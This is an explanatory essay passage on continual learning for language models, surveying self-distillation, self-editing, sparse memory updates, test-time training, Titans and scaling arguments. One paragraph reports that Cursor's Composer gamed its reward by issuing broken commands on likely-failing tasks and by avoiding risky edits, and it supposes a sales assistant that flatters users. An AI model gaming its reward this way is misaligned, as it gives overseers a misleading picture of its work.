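Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long, and the model still lost some of its earlier abilities. Its success also depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights. It did four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion, the largest size tested. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first. They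 leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work, and an employee's hasty correction is much less useful for training than an expert's worked answer.

### Learning from error messages

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback on the model's own attempts instead of demonstrations. If the model's program crashes, for example, the feedback might be an error message reporting a division by zero on line 73. The teacher is the same model with this message in its context, along with a successful attempt at the same problem if the model has produced one.

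A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights improved its accuracy on 131 competitive programming problems from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent after training on them. Training with GRPO reached 41.2 per cent, a result the model matched with a quarter as many attempts. Because the model practised on the same problems it was tested on, with a random half of the final tests as feedback, these figures show how well it learned those problems rather than how much it improved at programming in general. Its average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4. The largest drop was in creative writing, from 13.7 to 11.1, while its score on a broad knowledge exam rose slightly.

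Hübotter and colleagues came closer to learning in use in another experiment, where they gave the model one very hard problem at a time and updated its weights after each batch of 16 failed attempts. They tried nine problems and allowed up to 2,750 attempts.

| How the model used its failed attempts | Solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on the feedback | 53.2% |
| Ignored them and tried again | 41.5% |
| Kept the feedback in its context | 35.6% |

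Here, putting the feedback into the weights worked better than keeping it in the context. But the prompt could hold only 32,000 tokens, so after about 1,000 attempts the software had to discard the oldest feedback. Keeping feedback in the context might work much better with a million-token window.

### Models that write their own lessons

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by adding a model's own inferences to the training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such data better. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of implications, called a self-edit, and SEAL trains a low-rank adapter on it. The outer loop compares five self-edits for each passage by testing each adapted model on questions about the passage, with the passage removed. It then trains the model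 to write more self-edits like the best one.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself. Training on implications it wrote itself raised its score to 39.7 per cent, and after two rounds of the outer loop, this training raised it to 47.0 per cent. Training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised it to 46.3 per cent.

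In a second test, a Llama model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edits specified how to vary the examples and what learning rate to use. Of 40 self-edits for eight new puzzles, 29 (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before the outer loop. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in its context. The test was easy in one respect, because Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with good training settings. With settings chosen by people, it solved all of them.

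SEAL still forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. When the model learned passages one at a time, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, though it never collapsed. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 in the two rounds would take four to six hours if run one after another. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and a company that corrects its assistant won't usually write questions and answers to go with the correction. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions.

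### Giving new facts their own weights

In the two-weight example, training on a new input damaged an old answer because both inputs used the same weight. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduce this overlap by changing only weights that other inputs rarely use. This requires a small change to the network. In one middle layer of a 22-layer model, which has 1.3 billion weights without this change, they replaced the part that follows attention with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are trained weights instead of activations. Each token reads only about a hundred slots.

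To learn a fact, the software first counts which slots the model reads while processing it. It then checks how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text use each slot. If b is that number, the slot's score is:

score = (slot's share of all reads for the new fact) × ln[1,001 / (b + 1)]

A slot that helps with grammar might account for 5 per cent of the reads but appear in all 1,000 batches, so its score is 0.05 × ln 1 = 0. A slot that accounts for 2 per cent of the reads but appears in only nine batches scores 0.02 × ln 100.1 = 0.09. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

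Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on a separate set of general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training changed all the weights, 71 per cent with a low-rank adapter, and 11 per cent with sparse updates. Sparse updates also taught the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Part of their advantage came from using a different optimiser, the rule that sets the size of each training step, but they still caused less forgetting when every method used the same one.

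The model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. Adding a memory layer is strictly an architectural change, so this work gives the argument's conclusion some support. But replacing part of one layer out of 22 is not a major change.

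Both papers tested factual learning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. Their larger aim is for programming agents to improve with experience, but they haven't tested that yet.

### An adapter in less than a second

All these methods need gradient steps for each new lesson. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by training a second network to produce adapters. The main model, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, processes a document with its weights frozen. The second network, which has 309 million weights, converts the resulting activations into a low-rank adapter. It is trained on a large collection of documents to produce adapters that make the main model answer as it would with the document in context. After that training, it can produce an adapter for a new document in a single pass.

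On a reading comprehension test, the adapted model scored 82.5 per cent as high as it did with the passage in context. Producing the adapter took less than a second. Training a separate adapter for each passage gave worse results and took more than 100 seconds, because the software first had to generate practice questions. In an artificial test, the adapted model had almost perfect accuracy in recalling a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens of filler, although the main model's context window held only 8,000.

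Removing the adapter restores the main model exactly, so the model forgets nothing permanently. But Charakorn and colleagues suspect that, while the adapter is in place, the model may treat every question as if it were about the document.

This method would be better suited to learning from a company handbook than from six months of work. The adapter's rank grows by 8 for every 8,000 tokens, so an employee's 12 million tokens would produce an adapter of rank 12,000. For the 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix in the previous section, that adapter would contain about 197 million numbers, nearly three times as many as the matrix.

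### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already updates commercial models several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

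0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems mainly to have learned when to suggest nothing, which is useful but different from getting better at programming.

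*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor built Composer by further training an open-source model, so it didn't have to invent a new one. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and checks the result on programming tests.

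In a controlled comparison, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and they don't show how much further the model would improve over months of updates. Cursor also still trains new versions in other ways, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that version's improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

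Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the reward. The errors were fairly easy to see in programming, but it might be harder to catch a sales assistant that learned to please its users by agreeing with their forecasts.

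Cursor's system closely resembles the frequent fine-tuning in the *AI 2027* scenario, and it shows that a deployed model's weights can be updated from use. But it learns from a large population of users, not from any one of them. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and they need large batches to make progress. One company's correction about its financial year would almost certainly have no noticeable effect among billions of other tokens. Jackson and colleagues are exploring models for particular organisations, which would be closer to what Patel wants.

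### Facts and skills, or new concepts?

Byrnes could accept all of these results without changing his mind. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he again attributes any learning by a continually fine-tuned model to the code that runs the training. He takes no position on whether such systems can work.

This distinction supports his argument about context, since it explains why a model with fixed weights might need outside help. It gives little support to premise 4, which is about whether developers can update transformers well enough, because an employer wouldn't care whether the learning happened in the forward pass or in a training program that ran overnight. SEAL also makes the distinction harder to draw, because the model chooses its own training material and, for the puzzles, its own learning rate.

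The more serious objection is that these methods may only store facts and strengthen existing skills. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra text in its context. If Byrnes is right that a model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its context, the teacher will understand the book no better than the student does, and the student will learn nothing useful from it. The poor results for a model with 3 billion weights show that this can happen.

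Some evidence suggests that self-distillation can do more than make familiar answers more likely. If it did only that, the original model should catch up when given many attempts at each question. Shenfeld and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts, and the trained model still did better. Hübotter and colleagues tested very hard problems, including one that both methods with fixed weights failed to solve in 2,750 attempts. The model that updated its weights first solved it after 321. When they instead added a single round of feedback to the original model's context, it never produced a correct answer on 78 per cent of the hard problems in their tests. The updated model got further because each update built on the previous one.

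Byrnes's human student learns in the same way. In the earlier illustration, a network could build only ten new concepts in one pass. If an update put those ten into the weights, the next pass might have layers free to build ten more. Nobody has shown that updates can do this with concepts that are new to a model, and even a difficult programming problem may need only an unusual combination of familiar ideas.

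The linear algebra test could settle much of this if it included weight updates. Developers would remove the subject from a model's training data, then compare three copies of the model with the same amount of computation:

- The first copy keeps its weights fixed, has all the textbooks in its context and can write as many notes as it likes.
- The second trains on all the textbooks at once.
- The third studies one chapter at a time. It does the exercises, gets feedback, and updates its weights by self-distillation before starting the next chapter.

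All three copies would then answer new questions without the books, though the first would keep its context. The developers would also test the copies on older subjects to measure forgetting. Some of the new questions would need one new concept and others a long chain of them. If updates can build concepts on top of one another, the third copy should pull ahead as the chains get longer. If it does well on definitions but fails on long chains, the objection is right about this method.

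A simpler experiment would be enough for ordinary office work. Researchers could run the same model with self-distillation and with plain context on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, which already accepts systems that change their weights, and compare the gains.

Even if the third copy failed the linear algebra test, the cause might be self-distillation rather than the transformer. To show that the architecture was responsible, researchers would have to find that other training methods also failed with the transformer, and then that a network with a different architecture learned the subject from the same books and exercises.

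## What do proposed new architectures add?

In self-distillation, a separate training program changes the transformer's weights between uses. Some newer designs build this updating into the network, so that running the model on a text also changes some of its weights. If premise 4 is true and developers can't update current transformers well enough, such a design might be the architectural change that the argument requires.

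### A small model inside each layer

Any layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones needs a store, a rule for updating it and a rule for reading it. In ordinary attention, the store is the KV cache, which keeps everything, but each new token takes more computation as the text grows. A recurrent network has a store of fixed size, so every token takes the same amount of computation, but the network has to compress the text to fit.

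Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, propose a recurrent layer whose store is itself a small model, f, with weights W. The layer turns each token into a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It then trains the small model to produce the value when given the key:

- Error: ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²
- Update: W_new = W_old − η × (slope of ℓ at W_old)
- Output: f(q; W_new)

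Suppose W is a single number, f multiplies its input by W, W starts at 0 and the step size η is 0.25. A token with key 1 and value 2 gives a slope of 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so W rises to 1. If the same pair appears again, the slope is −2 and W rises to 1.5. A query of 1 now returns 1.5, close to the correct value of 2. After two million tokens, this layer would still store one number, while a cache would have two million entries. But if a third token had key 1 and value 0, it would lower W to 0.75, whereas a cache would keep all three entries.

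Ordinary training sets the weights that produce the keys, values and queries, and these weights stay fixed during use. Ordinary training therefore determines which features of a text the small model learns.

Sun and colleagues tested networks with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The predictions of Mamba, a leading recurrent design, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while those of networks with the new layers kept improving, as a transformer's did. The version with the more powerful small model did best on long texts, but it was slow because it moved so much data in and out of the chip's memory.

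### Preparing a transformer for updates

Several of the same researchers later dropped the special layer. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. As the model processes a text, it keeps training on it by predicting each next token, taking a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens. These steps change only the feed-forward layers (which follow attention) in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

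Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that work well as they are. Here the model needs starting weights that work well after updates. If W₀ is the starting point and W_(t−1) is what the weights have become by token t, the two kinds of training minimise different averages:

- Ordinary training: average of error_t(W₀)
- End-to-end training: average of error_t(W_(t−1))

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and processes two equally common kinds of text. Its error is w² on one kind and 2(w − 3)² on the other. Ordinary training settles on w = 2, which gives the lowest average error without updates. One gradient step of size 0.25 then takes w to 1 on the first kind of text and 3 on the second, leaving errors of 1 and 0. A model that started at w = 0 would stay there on the first kind and move to 3 on the second, with no error on either. End-to-end training finds such starting points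 by running the updates during training and adjusting the starting weights, W₀, to reduce the error after those updates.

In a small test without attention, updates from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, but with end-to-end training the model did almost as well as one with full attention. Tandon and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens of context, their method made the best predictions of all those they compared, and a transformer with the same short attention but no updates made the worst. Their method kept the same lead over full attention at every context length they tried.

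That lead is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because most of it came from the early part of each text, including the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any update. The researchers suggest that the model does better there because its starting weights have to suit only the next stretch of text, while fixed weights have to suit every position. The large improvement over short attention alone is better evidence that the updates work.

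The model did much worse on the recall tests, where it had to find a short string hidden in a long, unrelated text. This table shows the results for the easiest version, along with the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token attention window.

| Length of text | Share within the window | Recall with full attention | Recall with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
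| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 6% |

The last column follows the second almost exactly. If the string was equally likely to be anywhere in the text, this suggests that the model found it only when it was still within reach of attention, and that the updates did not improve recall. Tandon and colleagues expected something like this because compression leaves out details that look irrelevant. They compare it to a student who forgets a lecturer's first word but keeps the intuition. That kind of memory suits Patel's editors, who needed a sense of taste more than a transcript, but the sales assistant needs to retain one specific sentence about April.

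The method processes a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention, but training is slower because adjusting W₀ requires gradients of gradients. At 8,000 tokens, the length developers usually use for most pretraining, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. The researchers think developers could start from an existing transformer and add the new training at the end, but they leave that for future work.

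### Titans and surprise

Google's Titans, the design with a small memory module beside a larger core, uses a more elaborate update rule. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the slope of the error as a measure of surprise. If the memory already returns the right value for a key, the slope is zero and there is nothing to write. A poor prediction produces a steep slope and a large change. In full, the memory M changes like this:

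- S_new = η × S_old − θ × (slope of the error)
- M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

S carries surprise forward from one token to the next, because the important part of a passage often follows the surprising word. α controls how much of the memory is erased, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The network sets new values of η, θ and α for each token.

For example, let M be a single number, currently 2, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0. A token with key 1 and value 5 gives a slope of −6, so S becomes 0.6 and M rises to 2.6. Even if the next token causes no surprise, S is still 0.3 and M rises to 2.9. "April" would probably surprise a sales assistant that had predicted January, as its employer would want. But a typing error would also cause surprise, so whether the memory stores useful information depends a good deal on how well the network learned to set θ, η and α during training.

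Behrouz and colleagues trained versions of Titans with 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the two best versions averaged 52.5 per cent on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the best earlier hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. One version found a string hidden in 16,000 tokens at least 95 per cent of the time. They also report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens, and that a small version beat GPT-4 at combining facts scattered through very long documents. They had fine-tuned the small version for that benchmark, but apparently not GPT-4.

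The Titans team planned to release its code soon, but in October 2025, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) reported in *Titans Revisited* that it was still missing. They also found that the description left out important details, such as the number of attention layers. Di Nepi and colleagues built their own small version, trying several options for the missing details. Adding the memory improved results in every comparison with attention alone. At predicting which film a person would watch next, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established transformer scored 0.45. The main handicap was that Titans cuts its input into chunks, and the researchers' hardware limited them to short ones.

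The last experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues is the most relevant to premise 4. They froze the core, as a provider would after release, and let only the memory keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly fell. They conclude that memory updates alone are not enough for meaningful learning during use, possibly because the frozen core keeps producing the same keys and values while the memory changes. They tested a lightweight version of the architecture, which also fell short of the original's forecasting results, so the result may not hold for a well-tuned large model. The experiment does show that a model's weights can change constantly during use without the model improving.

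### Blocks that update at different rates

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer's attention takes in every new token immediately, while its feed-forward layers never change after training. It proposes filling the gap between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward blocks. Block i updates once every C_i tokens, using the gradients it has accumulated since its last update.

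Suppose that three blocks update every 1,000, 30,000 and 1 million tokens. Over an employee's six months, or 12 million tokens, they would update 12,000, 400 and 12 times. The fast block could learn about today's project and soon forget it, while the slow one would change only in response to what kept recurring. If an update erases something useful from a fast block, a slower block may still have it. The design is inspired by the brain, where memories become stable partly while a person is awake and partly through replay during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues imitate only the waking part, though they consider sleep replay at least as important.

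Their model, Hope, combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also generates its own training targets. Hope doesn't require training from scratch. They took Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, made the existing feed-forward blocks updatable at different rates, and continued pretraining for 15 billion tokens. They then tested whether the models could keep learning new categories, such as 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. Hope was more accurate than the other methods, including an unconverted Llama that had the same extra pretraining and learned from examples in its context. This is encouraging, but sorting short questions into categories is much simpler than learning a job.

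### Is the correction still there on Tuesday?

| Design | What changes during use | Size of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | A small model in each layer | 125 million to 1.3 billion |
| End-to-end test-time training | A quarter of the feed-forward layers | 125 million to 3 billion |
| Titans | A separate memory module | 170 million to 760 million |
| Hope | Feed-forward blocks, at different rates | 3 billion and 8 billion (converted Llama 3) |

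The models in these experiments are all far smaller than the leading commercial models. A company could have tried such a design privately at a much larger scale, since the leading developers don't publish their models' full designs.

The experiments don't show learning over weeks either. At the earlier estimate of 200 tokens a minute, 128,000 tokens is about 11 hours of office work, and the two million tokens reported for Titans is about a month. But the long tests measure whether a model can find and combine facts in a document, and a model could pass them without getting any better at its work over the month.

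The weights in test-time training also normally reset between texts, as they do in In-place TTT, so a correction learned from one text would be lost before the next. Behrouz and colleagues class these methods as in-context learning because what the model has learned disappears with the context. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents another memory module of this kind, uses the term "test time memorization" for the same reason. Even Hope has a variant that resets its faster blocks whenever their stretch of context ends.

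A provider could save the changed weights after one session and load them for the next. In a 760-million-weight model, end-to-end test-time training changes 88 million weights, however long the text. At two bytes each, they would take up 176 MB, which is small enough to store for each customer. But every customer would then have a different model, and the provider would again have to deal with forgetting, false lessons and safety tests that no longer apply. The new architectures make updates faster and prepare the model better for them, but they don't remove these problems.

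### Two more radical programmes

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed want to get rid of the separate training phase. In Sutton's OaK design, short for "options and knowledge", every part of the agent keeps learning from the agent's own experience for as long as it runs. The agent sets itself smaller problems, learns ways of solving them and what each way leads to, and uses this knowledge to plan. This answers premise 2 more directly than any memory module, since the agent would learn only on the job. The experiments with continual backpropagation support only a small part of this plan, and they don't show that an agent could learn language, science or office work without pretraining.

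Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks language models are the wrong route, but mostly for a different reason. He wants systems built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. The system can then compare plans before choosing one. The model would predict abstract features of the situation and leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Meta's 2025 model V-JEPA 2 learned from video in roughly this way and could then plan simple movements for a robot arm. It did so with weights that its developers had already trained, so a world model can be as fixed after release as a language model. If LeCun is right, language models lack something important, but that wouldn't make premise 4 true.

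### How new is the architecture?

The argument's conclusion calls for a major architectural change, but it is hard to say whether these designs would count as one. Sun and colleagues proved that if the small model in their layer is linear, starts at zero and computes all its slopes from that starting point, the layer is exactly linear attention, the simplified form that von Oswald and colleagues used. Ordinary attention fits the same framework if the learner stores every example and compares new inputs with them. Mathematically, a KV cache and weights that change during use are both ways of learning from a text, though the cache keeps the examples while the weights summarise them.

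Simpler relatives of these layers are already in use at larger scales. According to Tandon and colleagues, the large model Kimi Linear includes Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that can be derived as a kind of test-time training. They describe their own method as continual learning "rather than architecture design", and one of their measurements supports this. Their modified network had an error of 2.825 with the updates switched off, almost the same as the ordinary transformer's 2.827, and 2.805 with them on, so nearly all the improvement came from the training procedure. Hope's designers likewise treat the ordinary transformer as a special case of their memory system, with one block that never updates.

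Titans more clearly has a new layout. In theory it can also solve problems that a transformer can't solve in a single forward pass, because each state of its memory depends on the one before. This is relevant to Byrnes's argument about serial depth, but nobody has tested whether Titans can learn linear algebra from a textbook. If one of the other designs succeeded, both sides could claim to have been right, because developers would have changed the network, but mostly by retraining an existing transformer.

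### Would a new paradigm take long?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if language models need replacing, though many people infer that it must be. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun usually think the mistake was the step to language models and transformers, which was taken only nine years ago.

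To estimate the wait for another step of that size, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. A common form of the rule is:

chance of a successor within s years = s/(t + s)

For the transformer, t is 9, which gives an even chance of a successor within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance of a successor within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take roughly the same time, three to five years.

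He adds that companies already have the chips to scale up a new design quickly, whereas the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. They also have little reason to look for a replacement while language models keep improving. He expects that if progress stopped, companies would spend a few confused months trying out the proposals they already had, and progress would then resume from where it left off.

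The first part of this argument is persuasive against anyone who assumes a new paradigm won't arrive in their lifetime. But the rule estimates when something will replace the transformer, and the replacement might not be what AGI needs. If AGI needed two independent advances, each with a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then would be only about 6 per cent. The estimate also depends heavily on which step went wrong. Someone who traced the mistake to the neural networks of the 1950s would get about 70 years. Alexander accepts that easy discoveries may run out, but he thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually help from AI itself, will make up for it.

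His estimate of a few months of confusion looks optimistic for the proposals in this section. End-to-end test-time training runs on standard hardware, which supports him, but it is slow to train and poor at recall, and Di Nepi and colleagues had trouble working out how Titans was built. A design like Sutton's might also take longer because an agent that learns from six months of real work needs somebody to give it that work, whereas more chips can speed up training on existing text. Many copies could gather experience in parallel and share it, but they would still have to wait until June to see how a decision made in January had turned out by then.

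## Can more training make up for the lack of online learning?

The second common reply to the argument is that more of the training developers already do will make the gap unimportant, without a new architecture or weight updates during use. Patel set out the case for this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) before disputing it. He writes that AI companies are betting on RLVR. If a model practises millions of automatically checkable tasks in thousands of environments, it may learn to solve problems in general, including how to make progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters of the bet point out that researchers in natural language processing once had a long list of supposedly fundamental problems, and that training bigger models solved most of them.

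Supporters admit that models learn very inefficiently during training. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a training run cost $5 billion and the model served 10 billion sessions, training would cost 50 cents per session. Users only need the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have become better at this with more reinforcement learning. The recent gains on *Earthborne Rangers* and ARC-AGI-3 fit this claim. If a session could also hold months of work, the model's weights might never need to change after training.

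Patel makes a similar point in a slightly earlier essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. A model can learn that way because it isn't limited to a human lifetime, and afterwards every copy has the skill.

### Each model teaches the next

Someone could also argue that even if no single model learns from its work, a series of models does. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2025), thought that much of the point of OpenAI's o1 was to generate training data for its successor. When o1 reached a right answer after failed attempts, developers could cut those attempts from its transcript and train the next model on the rest. The next model might then produce on its first try a solution that o1 had to search for.

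Under Premise 2, the learner doesn't have to be a single set of weights. If a company replaced its sales assistant every few months with one trained on the old one's mistakes, the summaries would keep improving, and Cursor already does something like this several times a day. Companies also have plenty of unused training material. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computation goes to running models for users, and he complains that this work does almost nothing to improve them. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom exercises but never allowed to take an internship.

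However, a successor model shared by all users can learn only what is generally useful. It might learn to ask each company when its financial year begins, but it wouldn't learn that a particular company's begins in April. Gwern's method also needs a way to recognise a right answer, which is easy in arithmetic but hard in podcast editing. Training successive models is therefore a reasonable substitute for learning on the job only when the lessons are general.

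### What the trends show

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known evidence that models with fixed weights can do longer and longer tasks. It gives models tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

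| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row shows only that the model had reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

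Patel's editor needed about 1,000 hours to learn the job. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a 1,000-hour one would take models roughly six doublings, or about 18 months at one doubling every 89 days and three and a half years at one every seven months. But a model with a 1,000-hour horizon could finish half of all self-contained tasks of that length, whereas the editor spent much of her 1,000 hours finding out what the task was, because nobody could have written down the host's taste at the start.

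The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, has no such ceiling yet. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since April 2024.

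Both trends are strong evidence that new releases keep getting better at tasks whose results someone can check. They are much weaker evidence about work that developers can't turn into practice tasks, because the tests include hardly any of it. The scaling reply holds only if skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to that work.

### Practice that nobody can repeat

Patel sees a warning in how slowly models have learned to operate ordinary websites and applications. Progress has lagged well behind programming, even though results, such as whether a parcel was ordered, are easy to check. He mentions other causes, including a shortage of visual training data, but thinks people underrate the need for a task to also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run a great many attempts from the same starting point.

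GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, requires repeated attempts at the same task so that their results can be compared. AI developers can get these in programming by giving a thousand agents identical copies of a project with a feature missing. They can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Patel expects this problem to go away once models can program well enough to build accurate copies of Slack, Gmail and other applications to practise on. But nobody can build a copy of an election or a new business. An attempt might take years, and no one can rerun it with one decision changed to find out what made the difference. He asks whether a model with endless RLVR training could have advised Lyndon Johnson better than his own judgement did in the 1948 Senate race, or built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002.

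Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the data needed to train models for most work doesn't exist. The internet contains a huge amount of computer code, which is the product of programming, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares training a model on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better simulations won't help if success depends on what customers want, because customers reveal that only by responding to a real product.

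Even in programming, work can pass an automatic check without being useful. Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. He also notes that an engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, typically spends a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. Reed takes this piecemeal work as a sign that the models generalise poorly, as Patel does with the training in Excel. But in both cases, a company may want a valuable skill now even if it would have emerged later by itself.

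People can't replay an election either, but some still become good at politics by drawing on other experience and learning a lot from each campaign. So the scaling reply could still work despite the limits on repetition, depending on how well RLVR generalises. Patel calls that an open empirical question. His evidence that it generalises poorly is Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because a model can lose track of a distant fact for reasons that have little to do with whether practice at accounting helps it run a business.

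### How much less efficiently do models learn?

If each attempt is expensive, a learner has to get a lot out of it. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the gap "close to a million fold", but the ratio varies with the size of the training set:

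- 10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000
- 200 trillion ÷ 200 million = 1,000,000

The number also depends on what counts as data. Patel accepts that including everything a child sees and feels would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he argues that blind people and deaf people receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent. Evolution may also have given people a head start, but he notes that the human genome is only about 3 GB, far too small to hold the weights of a pretrained model, which take up terabytes.

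A bigger model learns more from each token, so perhaps the gap would close if models were as large as the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, to argue that it wouldn't. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, the law predicts an error of:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two fractions are roughly equal when developers divide computation well between model size and training data. If each is 0.1, an infinitely large model would reduce the first to zero, so the second could rise to 0.2 without making the model worse. D could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is about 12 with the original paper's β of 0.28 and close to Patel's figure of 10. Dividing a gap of 50,000 by 12 still leaves more than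 4,000. The law therefore does not support the idea that size alone is enough, though it comes from ordinary training runs and may not hold for a network with vastly more weights than tokens.

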